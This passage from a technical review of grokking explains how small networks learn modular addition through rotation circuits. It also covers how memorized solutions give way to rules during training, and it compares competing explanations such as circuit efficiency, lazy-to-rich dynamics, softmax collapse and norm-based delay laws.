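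cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the score the algorithm requires. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. When several neurons have evenly spread phases, their errors point in evenly spread directions and add up to zero. The first term is the same for every neuron, so it accumulates.

Three neurons are enough to show this for 5 + 4 modulo 7. Give them frequency 1 and phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Their squared inputs are 1.26, 0.43 and 3.17, and multiplying these by the output weights gives:

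| Candidate | Phase 0° | Phase 60° | Phase 120° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | −0.22 | −1.59 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.43 | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| **2** | **−0.28** | **−0.32** | **3.03** | **2.44** |
| 3 | −1.14 | 0.03 | 2.62 | 1.52 |
| 4 | −1.14 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.54 |
| 5 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −2.33 | −2.19 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.16 | −3.14 | −2.19 |

No single neuron computes the sum. The output weights are the same for every question, so the neuron with phase 0 always adds most to candidate 0, the next neuron adds most to candidate 5, and the last adds most to candidate 2. The inputs determine only how much each neuron adds. Each candidate's total, however, is exactly 2.44 times its frequency 1 score in the earlier table. He and colleagues compare the process to a majority vote.

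To test whether this variety matters, they built networks with 128 neurons and waves of a fixed size. With evenly spread phases, the loss was 1.64 for a single frequency, 0.03 for four and nearly zero for all eleven. With all eleven frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

One error remains even when the phases are perfectly spread. The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) depends on the two inputs but not on the phase, so adding more neurons can't cancel it. Multiplying it out and summing over all frequencies produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, they fall on 3 and 1. With suitably scaled waves at all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25, the false peaks 0.375 and the other candidates −0.5. The network still answers correctly, and larger output weights can raise its confidence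 as high as needed. This factor is mostly absent from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, and it helps distinguish two algorithms that networks learn for the same task.

The networks in these experiments used ReLU rather than squaring their inputs. But ReLU equals half the input plus half its absolute value. The first term cancels across evenly spread phases, and the second gives the same output for an input and its negative, as squaring does. He and colleagues confirmed that the second term is the one that matters by replacing ReLU in a trained network. The network still answered every sum correctly when they substituted the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing among 23 answers, when they substituted the unchanged input or its cube.

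Yip and colleagues analyzed ReLU directly, in a transformer that adds modulo 59 and always gives a and b equal attention. With infinitely many neurons, one for every phase, the total contribution to candidate c would be the area under a curve. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, this area is exactly ⅔cos(w(a+b−c)). A real layer has a limited number of neurons at each frequency, and each acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area. The approximation is good because the phases are nearly evenly spread.

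### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues explain how one of them takes over with equations for the early part of training, when the weights are still small and the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the height of the wave in the input weights, β its height in the output weights, and D the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase. If the neurons square their inputs and training uses the whole table, then approximately

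rate of growth of α = 2p × α × β × cos(D)

rate of growth of β = p × α² × cos(D)

Each frequency grows without affecting the others. It grows fastest when D is near zero. Training also pushes D towards zero, which is why the finished network has doubled phases. Because the growth rates involve products of the heights, a wave that is already high grows disproportionately fast.

For example, take two perfectly aligned frequencies, one of which starts 10% stronger than the other, with α and β in the ratio that these equations preserve. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold, so the stronger one is now 11 times as strong as the other. This holds while the weights are small enough for the equations to apply.

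He and colleagues call the process a lottery. They proved that if all the frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably wins. Chance differences in the starting weights would also explain why Nanda and colleagues found different key frequencies in each run. With ReLU, a little of the winning frequency leaks into its multiples, such as three and five times its value. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern of single frequencies and evenly spread phases for more general kinds of modular addition, including one that combines a three-hour clock with a five-hour clock.

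This account starts by dividing the weights into waves but doesn't explain why waves are the right units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the addition table, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Shifting a wave around the circle changes its phase but not its frequency. Early training updates depend mainly on these shifts, so each frequency develops separately.

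Wang and colleagues also found that a neuron grows only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly before weight decay has shrunk the neuron too far. In their experiments, most neurons faded towards zero, and the few that grew were concentrated on one frequency.

Training doesn't force every neuron into this pattern. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a lone ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, can end up with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. From some starting weights, the neuron stops responding to any input. From others, it responds to only one cell of the table and learns that cell's answer, which makes it in effect a lookup table with a single entry. The result doesn't conflict with the findings about large networks, because a lone neuron could never solve the whole task.

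## What changes inside the network during training

Nanda and colleagues found the rotation algorithm in a network that had finished training. To see when the algorithm formed, they measured how much the network's answers depended on its five key frequencies at earlier points in the same run.

### Restricted and excluded loss

They defined two measures, which both begin by rewriting the network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b:

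- Restricted loss is the loss after removing every wave except those in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low when the rotation algorithm can do the task by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can produce its training answers without rotation.

Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorized answers are spread thinly over all 12,769 wave components, as they should be if they follow no pattern across the table. Removing a few components should then hardly affect them.

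A network that has only memorized its training answers therefore has a low excluded loss and a high restricted loss. The reverse is true of a network that computes its answers only by rotation, though the two can have the same ordinary training loss.

To compute either measure, researchers must already know which frequencies the network will use once trained, and these differ from run to run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers can therefore use the two losses to reconstruct a run after it ends, but not to forecast it.

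### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

In the main run modulo 113, the measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Approximate epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

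During memorization, the network learned its training answers without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, removing those frequencies did more and more damage to its training answers, so the network was coming to depend on them. With nothing removed, the training loss stayed flat for these 8,000 epochs, and the training answers alone would not have revealed the substantial change in how the network produced them.

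The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell more sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. The embedding and output weights also became much more concentrated on a few frequencies during cleanup.

The phases are less sharply separated than their names suggest. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, for example, so the circuit was still improving after the circuit formation phase.

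### Why held-out accuracy jumps

Varma and colleagues followed both solutions through a single training run, also modulo 113. They took the network's logits for every possible input and attributed the part consisting of waves in a + b − c to rotation and the rest to memorization.

The network reached perfect training accuracy by step 200. Over the next 1,300 steps, memorization and rotation both raised the correct logit further, even though the weights were shrinking. Rotation's contribution overtook memorization's at around step 1,500. But the held-out loss didn't start to fall until about step 3,500, and the network generalized well only by step 6,000.

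The delay arises because the memorizing part of the network still adds something to every logit on sums outside the training set, where these additions are unrelated to the right answer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis of modular addition to other operations, describes them as noise that hampers the general algorithm until cleanup.

A simple calculation shows how this noise can turn smooth growth into a jump. Suppose rotation puts the right answer ahead of 112 equally placed wrong answers, while memorization adds random, bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit. The right answer then comes out on top this often:

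| Lead from rotation | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 91% |

Reducing the noise has the same effect as increasing the lead. At a lead of 2, halving the noise raises accuracy from 31% to 91%, even though the rotation circuit doesn't change.

The run that Varma and colleagues followed is consistent with this account. After step 4,000, rotation's contribution to the correct logit fell and memorization's was already near zero, yet the held-out loss kept improving. They expect the network was removing wrong logits that memorization still produced on unseen sums.

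This way of splitting the logits can count some memorization as rotation, because both parts favor the same answer on training examples. Varma and colleagues warn that it tends to overestimate rotation and underestimate memorization, so the exact step at which one overtook the other is uncertain.

### What the memorizing solution is like

Varma and colleagues defined memorization as the remainder because they did not understand the algorithm behind it. Other researchers also tend to identify the memorizing solution by what it fails to do. Prakash and Martin (2026) write in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that memorization has no precise operational definition, and that researchers often infer it from perfect training accuracy and low test accuracy.

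Their experiments show why that inference is too coarse. They trained a network on handwritten digits without weight decay for about ten million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. By the usual test, the network had memorized its data both before and after the peak, but its weights were in very different states. One statistic, an exponent that falls as the weights in a layer become more strongly correlated, averaged 4.0 before generalization and 1.1 after the collapse. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost the ability to generalize when trained long enough.

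The most detailed look at a memorizing network comes from He and colleagues, who trained one with weight decay on 75% of the table for addition modulo 23. At the end of the memorization phase, around step 2,200, the network answered every training sum correctly. It also answered unseen sums correctly if the training set contained the same two numbers in the opposite order, which brought its test accuracy to about 70%. It got all other unseen sums wrong.

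The network adds the encodings of the two numbers together, so it can't distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. Its success on swapped pairs therefore isn't evidence that it had learned a rule. In this respect it resembled a lookup table for unordered pairs, whereas a literal lookup table would need separate entries for (3,8) and (8,3). Varma and colleagues note that networks can memorize with or without treating swapped pairs alike.

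The order in which the network memorized its examples fits the comparison to a paper table less well, because adding an entry to a table doesn't change the others. In the first 1,000 steps, the network mastered the sums that appeared in the training set in both orders. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training sums that appeared in only one order dropped from chance level to zero, and it learned those sums only afterwards. Learning some answers had interfered with others.

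In each neuron's weights, a single frequency had already begun to stand out, mixed with noise at other frequencies, a pattern He and colleagues call a "perturbed Fourier solution". Later training removed the extra frequencies. This gives some support to Ersoy and Wiesner's suggestion that memorizing and generalizing may be partial and complete stages of the same process.

That description may not carry over to the transformer modulo 113, where the eventual key frequencies played no part in the early training answers. The weights of the network modulo 23 also kept growing until about step 10,000, even as the held-out loss fell sharply, whereas the transformer's weights were already shrinking during circuit formation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) also found that weights shrank steadily. In the median run, their overall size at the onset of generalization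 was 42% of their size at memorization.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, calls the memorizing solution a "distributed lookup table". The phrase accurately describes which questions the network can answer, allowing for swapped pairs, but it is misleading if read as meaning that the network has separate entries it can add or erase one at a time.

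### Stored errors alongside a working rule

When every training answer is true, memorizing an answer and computing it from the rule give the same result, so it is hard to tell how much the network does of each. Training on some false answers makes the two distinguishable, because the rule never produces those answers.

Doshi and colleagues found both the rule and memorized errors in a network with 500 hidden neurons that added numbers modulo 97. About 1,650 of the roughly 4,700 answers it was trained on were wrong.

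To see whether different neurons did the two jobs, they scored each neuron by how wave-like its weights were. The score is 1 if the weights form a single wave and close to 0 if they are spread over many frequencies. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, starting from either end:

| Neurons removed first | False training answers reproduced | True training answers | Held-out answers |
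|---|---|---|---|
| Least wave-like | Steadily fewer | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
| Most wave-like | Still nearly all | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

Removing the least wave-like neurons lowered overall training accuracy to about 65%, the share of training answers that were true. The network no longer gave the false answers it had memorized, but it could still apply the rule. Removing each group of neurons damaged one ability and largely spared the other, which is good evidence that the groups had different functions.

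Strong weight decay had a similar effect during training. The network first learned both the rule and the false answers, and then its training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65% as it forgot the false ones. Accuracy fell because the rule gives different answers from the false ones. In an ordinary run, the rule gives the same answers that the network had stored, so cleanup doesn't show up in the training accuracy.

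Whether a network can memorize false answers and still generalize depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues trained a wider network, with a different activation function, on addition modulo 113 with 10% of the training answers false. Without weight decay, it fitted both the true and false training answers but got almost no unseen sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it did nearly perfectly on all three. At 0.0005 it generalized but no longer fitted the false answers, and at 0.001 training failed to converge.

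The neat division between neurons doesn't always hold either. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks on half of the table modulo 113, with up to 80% of the answers false. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the roughly 6,400 training answers were true. The networks did poorly on unseen sums, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on those sums became nearly perfect. The removed frequencies, run by themselves, could still fit many of the false answers but contributed little on unseen sums.

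The filter forces every neuron into the shape of a wave, but that alone would not produce the rule. Rotation also requires the phases of a neuron's input and output waves to match. Liu and Lu confirmed that the phases approximately matched, and the networks must have learned that relation in training, because the filter doesn't adjust phases.

Removing whole neurons helped much less than filtering frequencies. Much of the rule was therefore spread across neurons that also helped store false answers. The pruning result of Doshi and colleagues shows that a network can largely separate the two solutions, but not that networks generally do. Even the frequency filter doesn't divide the network cleanly, because the outputs of the two parts don't add up to the full network's output.

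Liu and Lu also found that networks fitted false answers slightly faster than true ones at the very start of training. Wang and colleagues explain this by counting pairs of examples that help each other. Early on, learning one example helps with any other that has the same answer and shares one of its input numbers. A correct addition table has no such pairs, because a + b changes whenever b does, but random answers create some by chance. If 10% of the answers in a full table modulo 113 are false, a false example has about two such partners on average, and a true one has about 0.2. This is further evidence against the idea that the network stores each example as a separate entry.

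### Signals that come before grokking

If the rule develops before held-out accuracy rises, some internal measurement might give early warning of grokking. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes one based on the network's last internal layer. It divides the distance between groups of inputs with different answers by the spread within each group. For multiplication modulo 97, this ratio crossed a preset threshold before grokking in all eight runs, by an average of 950 steps.

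A larger study, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), shows that such a lead proves little by itself. It tested a signal called synchronization, which measures how many neurons in a layer share the same dominant pattern. The nine tasks were multiplication modulo each of three primes and combining elements in six other systems, including permutations of five objects. Each task had 20 runs, and 179 of the 180 grokked.

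In all 179 runs, the network had memorized its training set before it grokked. For every task, memorization came before synchronization on average. Anything that changes while a network is fitting its training set will therefore come before grokking, whether or not it has anything to do with the rule. The timing of synchronization also poorly predicted when a run would grok. Across tasks, the rank correlation between the two times was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

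In the first version of the study, posted in June 2026, Sivasankar called synchronization a causal precursor of grokking, but withdrew that claim in the revision, partly because the supporting experiment did not manipulate synchronization itself. Golwala's further experiments have a similar problem. Golwala changed the learning rate or weight decay once the ratio had crossed its threshold, and either setting can affect grokking in other ways.

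The revised study still contains evidence that structure forms early. For multiplication, Sivasankar analyzed the same neuron activity with the possible answers listed in different orders. In all 60 networks, the signal appeared earliest when the list followed the order that turns multiplication into rotation. Memorization can't explain this difference, because its timing didn't depend on the order. With the moduli 59 and 97, lasting synchronization appeared between memorization and grokking in 35 of the 39 runs that reached it. With 113, it did so in only 12 of 20 runs. For permutations of five objects, it appeared before the network had finished memorizing in half of the runs.

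Restricted and excluded loss are calculated by removing part of the network's output and measuring the loss that results. If removing the key frequencies at epoch 5,000 makes the training answers worse, the network is using those frequencies at that point, whatever happens later. Both losses also change before grokking, but the evidence they provide doesn't depend on that timing.

At that point the network trained on addition modulo 113 was still far from generalizing, and cleanup had not begun. Its weights held both a partly formed rotation circuit and stored answers. A correct answer to a training sum could come partly from each, which makes it harder to decide how to credit that answer. The change from memorizing to generalizing is gradual, and for thousands of epochs in between neither description fits the network.

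## Why training replaces a stored table with a rule

A network that has memorized its training set already gives the right training answers, so accuracy can't explain why further training builds up a rule beside the stored answers and then removes the stored answers. Something else must keep changing the weights, and it must work against the stored answers more than against the rule. The most developed proposal is that stored answers require larger weights than the rule does.

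### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training favors efficient circuits because it rewards large correct logits and penalizes large weights. A network that contains both a memorizing circuit and a rotation circuit can shift strength from one to the other without changing its training logits. If the rotation circuit is more efficient, shifting strength towards it lowers the weight penalty and therefore the total loss.

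To calculate where this ends, they consider two circuits that give identical logits on the training examples. Let w_G be the strength of the generalizing circuit and w_M that of the memorizing circuit. P_G and P_M are the overall sizes of the weights that each needs at strength 1, so a smaller P means a more efficient circuit. Then

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × [(w_G^(1/κ) × P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) × P_M)²]

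On training examples, the cross-entropy depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. The number κ reflects the network's depth. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so making a circuit w times as strong requires scaling its weights by only w^(1/κ).

The team's simulation used P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. Here are four ways, using those values, to reach a logit of 9 for the correct answer on training examples. On unseen examples, the memorizing circuit adds its logit to a wrong answer.

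| Strength of rule | Strength of memorization | Penalty in brackets | Unseen example: right logit | Unseen example: wrong logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 156 | 0 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 39 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 36 | 8 | 1 |

All four rows have the same cross-entropy on the training set, and the last has the lowest penalty of any split. The memorizing circuit keeps a small share because each extra unit of a circuit's strength adds more penalty than the one before, so a first unit of memorization adds less than a ninth unit of the rule. For κ below 2, the penalty is lowest when each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which here is 1/P³. For κ of 2 or more, it is lowest when the more efficient circuit has all the strength.

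On this account, efficiency explains why training ends with the rule, but the delay also requires the rule to be slower to learn than memorization. In the simulation, each circuit's strength was the product of two trainable numbers, and each number grew at a rate proportional to the other. One of the memorizing circuit's numbers started at 1, while the corresponding number for the rule started at 0.005, so memorization grew first. The rule became significant only around step 2,500, then took over while the total size of the weights fell. The test loss never fell when the rule was less efficient than memorization, and it fell together with the training loss when both circuits learned at the same speed.

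The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. It doesn't show that real networks have them, because both of its circuits were fixed lookup tables. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had already found the rotation circuit and shown that it grows slowly. Varma and colleagues leave open why it grows more slowly than memorization.

### A critical amount of training data

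A memorizing circuit has to store another answer for each example added to the training set, whereas a circuit that computes the rule already gets the new example right. The weight decay penalty on memorizing should therefore grow with the training set, while the penalty on the rule stays the same. Memorizing should have the smaller penalty when there are only a few examples, and the two circuits are equally efficient at a critical dataset size. Changing the strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it shouldn't change the critical size.

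Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the table modulo 113 to compare how large the weights must be for memorizing and for using the rule. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained others on large parts of the table and kept those in which rotation supplied more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce a logit of a given size, but the networks that used the rule did not. The results varied widely with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights for a logit of the same size than some networks that used the rule.

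The account also implies that grokking can be reversed. If a network that has learned the rule from the whole table continues training on a part of it smaller than the critical size, it can lower its loss by storing those few answers instead. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, and then observed it. With small enough subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop came at nearly the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, for addition and for most of the other modular and permutation tasks they tried.

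Ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that often occurs when networks train on new material. In these experiments, the team only removed examples, so the network saw nothing new. Ungrokking is also strong evidence that a network that has found the rule may not keep it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and test accuracy might rise late but stop partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it, since a single circuit would take over for κ of 2 or more. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly ended in this state, one with 83% test accuracy. Other runs stayed there only temporarily. One with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, remained there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The researchers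 suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

The critical size, or how much data training needs to favor the rule, depends on the network's starting weights because they affect which circuits training finds. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical size oversimplified.

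### Delays without weight decay

The biggest gap in the efficiency account is that some networks grok without weight decay, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect, which adds to weight decay's. Other researchers give weight decay a smaller role. They propose that a network first fits its training data using the features it starts with, and only later learns features that suit the task.

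A simple model shows how a network can fit data without changing its features. It has a single weight w, outputs s(w² − 1), starts at w = 1 and has to output 1. If the scale s is 100, w has to move only to 1.005, and the slope of the output with respect to w changes by 0.5%. If s is 1, w has to move to 1.41, and the slope changes by 41%. With the large scale, the slope is so nearly constant that the model behaves like a weighted sum. For a full network with weights w and starting weights w₀, the corresponding approximation is

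f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (w − w₀) · ∇f(w₀, x)

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. These slopes act as fixed features of the input x, and training only decides how to combine them. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, or feature learning, the slopes themselves change substantially.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network reaches the memorizing solution during lazy training, when its features barely change. They tested the idea on a task whose answer is half the square of a weighted sum of D input numbers. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn this task, but a network that learns features can do it with a number proportional to D. Given an amount of data between the two, a network that starts out lazy fits its training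 set without generalizing, and improves on new inputs only when its features change.

The network grokked in this way with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and its weights grew as it did so. A two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay also grokked while its weights grew. An overall shrinking of the weights therefore cannot explain why either network generalized.

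The account also predicts that multiplying a network's output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, will lengthen the delay, and that a smaller constant will shorten it. Both happened in the experiments. Changing this constant alone removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting weights also make training lazier, and Kumar and colleagues think this explains why earlier work linked grokking to the size of the weights. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) adds that enlarging the target values has the same effect as scaling down the output, and treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization.

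Evidence also suggests that fixed features are not enough for modular addition. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, whose features never change, don't grok modular tasks. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) tracks how similar pairs of inputs are when represented by a two-layer network's features. These similarities changed drastically after the network had overfitted its training data, which is when feature learning should happen under this account.

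Weight decay is still important in some versions of this account. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large starting weights and a small amount of weight decay. Early training leads to a solution that overfits, and a different bias later corrects it. Gradient descent's tendency to widen the margin between right and wrong answers can also provide that later bias, although the transition may then be less sharp. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes how networks quickly approach the lazy solution, then drift slowly towards the rich one among weights that all fit the training data. In this framework, weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. The efficiency account is compatible with this because it concerns which solution has the lower total loss, not why the network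 reaches the other one first.

### Rounding errors in the loss

The lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why many networks trained with cross-entropy seem unable to grok without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace this failure to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

To turn logits into probabilities, softmax adds up their exponentials. Computers commonly store numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision adding anything smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. If a wrong answer's logit is 16 below the right answer's, its exponential is smaller than that fraction of the right answer's. When every wrong answer is that far below, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the example stops contributing to the updates that raise the right answer. The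 team calls this softmax collapse. With 64-bit numbers, it happens at a gap of about 36 logits.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the networks trained on 40% of the table, collapse began before test accuracy had improved. With more data, they began to generalize and then stopped when collapse set in. This happened later with 64-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit. To check that collapse was the cause, the team set the updates for the correct answers to zero, which stopped generalization in much the same way.

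They then replaced the exponential e^x with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. For a logit of 16, the exponential is about 8.9 million and the replacement is 17. With this change, which they call StableMax, networks grokked several standard tasks without any regularization, including addition with the same 40% of the table. The networks' weights grew substantially as they grokked.

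Rounding errors explain why some networks never generalize, but not why others take so long. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to how logits grow after a network has fit its training data. From then on, the updates mostly multiplied all the logits by the same number, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Their optimizer, ⊥Grad, removes this part of each update, and networks trained with it generalized quickly, without first overfitting.

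The delay also disappeared when the researchers encoded each number as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of the usual list of 113 digits. Memorizing became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. The addition table stayed the same, so the delay can't come from the arithmetic alone.

These experiments show that useless growth in the logits can delay generalization and that rounding errors can prevent it. They provide less evidence about why the rest of each update leads to a rule rather than a better-stored table. Explaining that still requires a reason for training to favor the rule, such as its efficiency or the features that gradient descent tends to learn.

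### Timing memorization and generalization separately

All these accounts assume that a network memorizes faster than it learns the rule. Song and Ye measured the two speeds separately, using transformers of many sizes trained on half of a modular division table. Memorization time was the number of epochs a network needed to fit 99% of a set of random labels containing as much information as the real training set. Generalization time was the number of epochs the same kind of network, trained on real division, needed to answer 99% of unseen examples correctly.

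Small networks generalized without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the training set. They took longer to memorize than to generalize. Larger networks did both faster, but memorization sped up more with size, so beyond some size networks memorized first.

Memorization time depended mainly on how much of its capacity a network had to use. The fitted curve gives about 37 epochs for a network that must fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 for one that must fill half. That would explain why large networks are more prone to grokking. The same table takes up a smaller share of their capacity, so they can store it before they learn the rule.

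For each of ten prime moduli, Song and Ye compared the network size at which the two times crossed with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed a delay. The two sizes rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But the crossing overestimated the size at which grokking began, typically by 48%. The gap varied with the training settings, so predicting an exact size requires recalibrating the method for each setup.

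Larger moduli were a harder test. The table grows roughly with the square of the modulus, which slows memorization, while the fitted generalization time falls slightly. Extrapolating from primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye calculated that the curves for memorization and generalization time would no longer cross beyond a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), so no network of any size would grok consistently. In the experiments, they still found five cases of consistent grokking above 168, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The fitted laws correctly predicted that grokking would disappear but put the limit somewhat too low.

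A network trained on real division may also be memorizing, which could change how long it takes to generalize. This weakness in the measurements is hard to avoid. The results are good evidence that grokking depends on competition between a faster and a slower process. They don't show why the slower one eventually wins, so they fit the efficiency and feature-learning accounts equally well.

### Predicting the delay from the size of the weights

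Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tried to predict the length of the delay itself. Their formula is close to the one in *Omnigrok*, except that the clock starts when the network has memorized its training set:

delay ∝ (1/γ) × ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here θ_mem is the weights at memorization, θ_post is the weights after generalization, and γ is the rate at which the squared size of the weights shrinks. If the weights are no larger at memorization than afterwards, they don't need to shrink, so the formula allows no delay. The proof assumes weight decay and a network that behaves almost linearly near its solutions. The network in the experiments was too narrow for the theory to guarantee this near-linear behavior.

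In 49 runs of modular addition with seven different moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The individual values agree less well. At the settings used, weight decay alone takes about 0.2% off the squared size of the weights at each step, which gives these predictions:

| Task | Squared size at memorization | Squared size after generalization | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
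|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,320 | 950 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,010 | 585 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 9,622 | 394 | 1,600 | 3,320 |

The formula ranks the addition tasks correctly but understates the differences between them. It also predicts that multiplication modulo 97 would take about 20% longer than addition with the same modulus, but it took three and a half times as long. Something other than the sizes of the weights must account for most of that difference.

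Truong and colleagues also used the law to make forecasts from only the measurements taken around the time of memorization. Across 60 runs of addition modulo 97, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average and were nearly always too high. That is accurate enough to help decide how long to keep training.

Varying the weight decay gave a more mixed result. All runs grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1, but few did at 2 and none at 5, where weight decay kept the network from building up a large memorizing solution. None grokked at 0.01 or below either, but those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, which was too short to show whether the networks would eventually have grokked. Since networks took about 12,700 steps to grok at a strength of 0.1, the formula implies that they would need more than 100,000 at 0.01.

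The law's clearest success is a case with no delay, on sparse parity, the test for an odd number of 1s that Pearce and colleagues also used. In all 15 runs, the network generalized no later than it fitted its training set, and its weights were larger at the end of training than at the fit. But Pearce and colleagues saw a delay on the same task at some strengths of weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues saw one without any weight decay, while the weights grew. Prieto and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the law, which Truong and colleagues limit to training with weight decay, but it shows that a network can grok without the mechanism the law describes.

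If large internal values make the delay possible, limiting them should remove it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, redesigned a transformer so that the signals passing between its layers always had the same overall size and its logits could not exceed a fixed limit. An ordinary transformer needed about 54,000 epochs to generalize on addition modulo 113. The redesigned one still used rotation, but it took about 2,400 epochs with weight decay and 2,480 without it, and its training and test accuracy rose together. Yildirim connects this to the norm-separation law because the redesigned network can't store information in the size of its signals. The connection is loose, since the law's formula is about weights, which the design doesn't limit.

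Two further results make a purely size-based explanation less likely. Forcing an ordinary transformer to pay equal attention to every symbol also removed the delay, although this does not limit the size of its signals. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects, the redesigned network memorized its training set in all ten runs but never generalized within 100,000 epochs, while ordinary transformers generalized in eight of ten. Limiting size, which had helped when the solution lay on a circle, apparently hindered generalization when the task required a different structure.

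### Which observations separate the accounts

The best-known facts about grokking fit every account. More training data shortens the delay before generalization, which could be because memorization becomes less efficient, because it becomes slower, because the network's starting features already suffice, or because softmax collapse comes later. Large starting weights lengthen the delay, either because weight decay has to shrink them further or because they make training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the link between weight size and grokking as a well-established correlation whose cause remains unclear.

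Networks that grok while their weights grow are more informative. They show that the weight norm need not shrink, so the norm-separation law applies only to training with weight decay. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, because a rule could still produce larger logits than a stored table for the same weight norm, even as that norm grows. But without weight decay, some other pressure must make that advantage matter.

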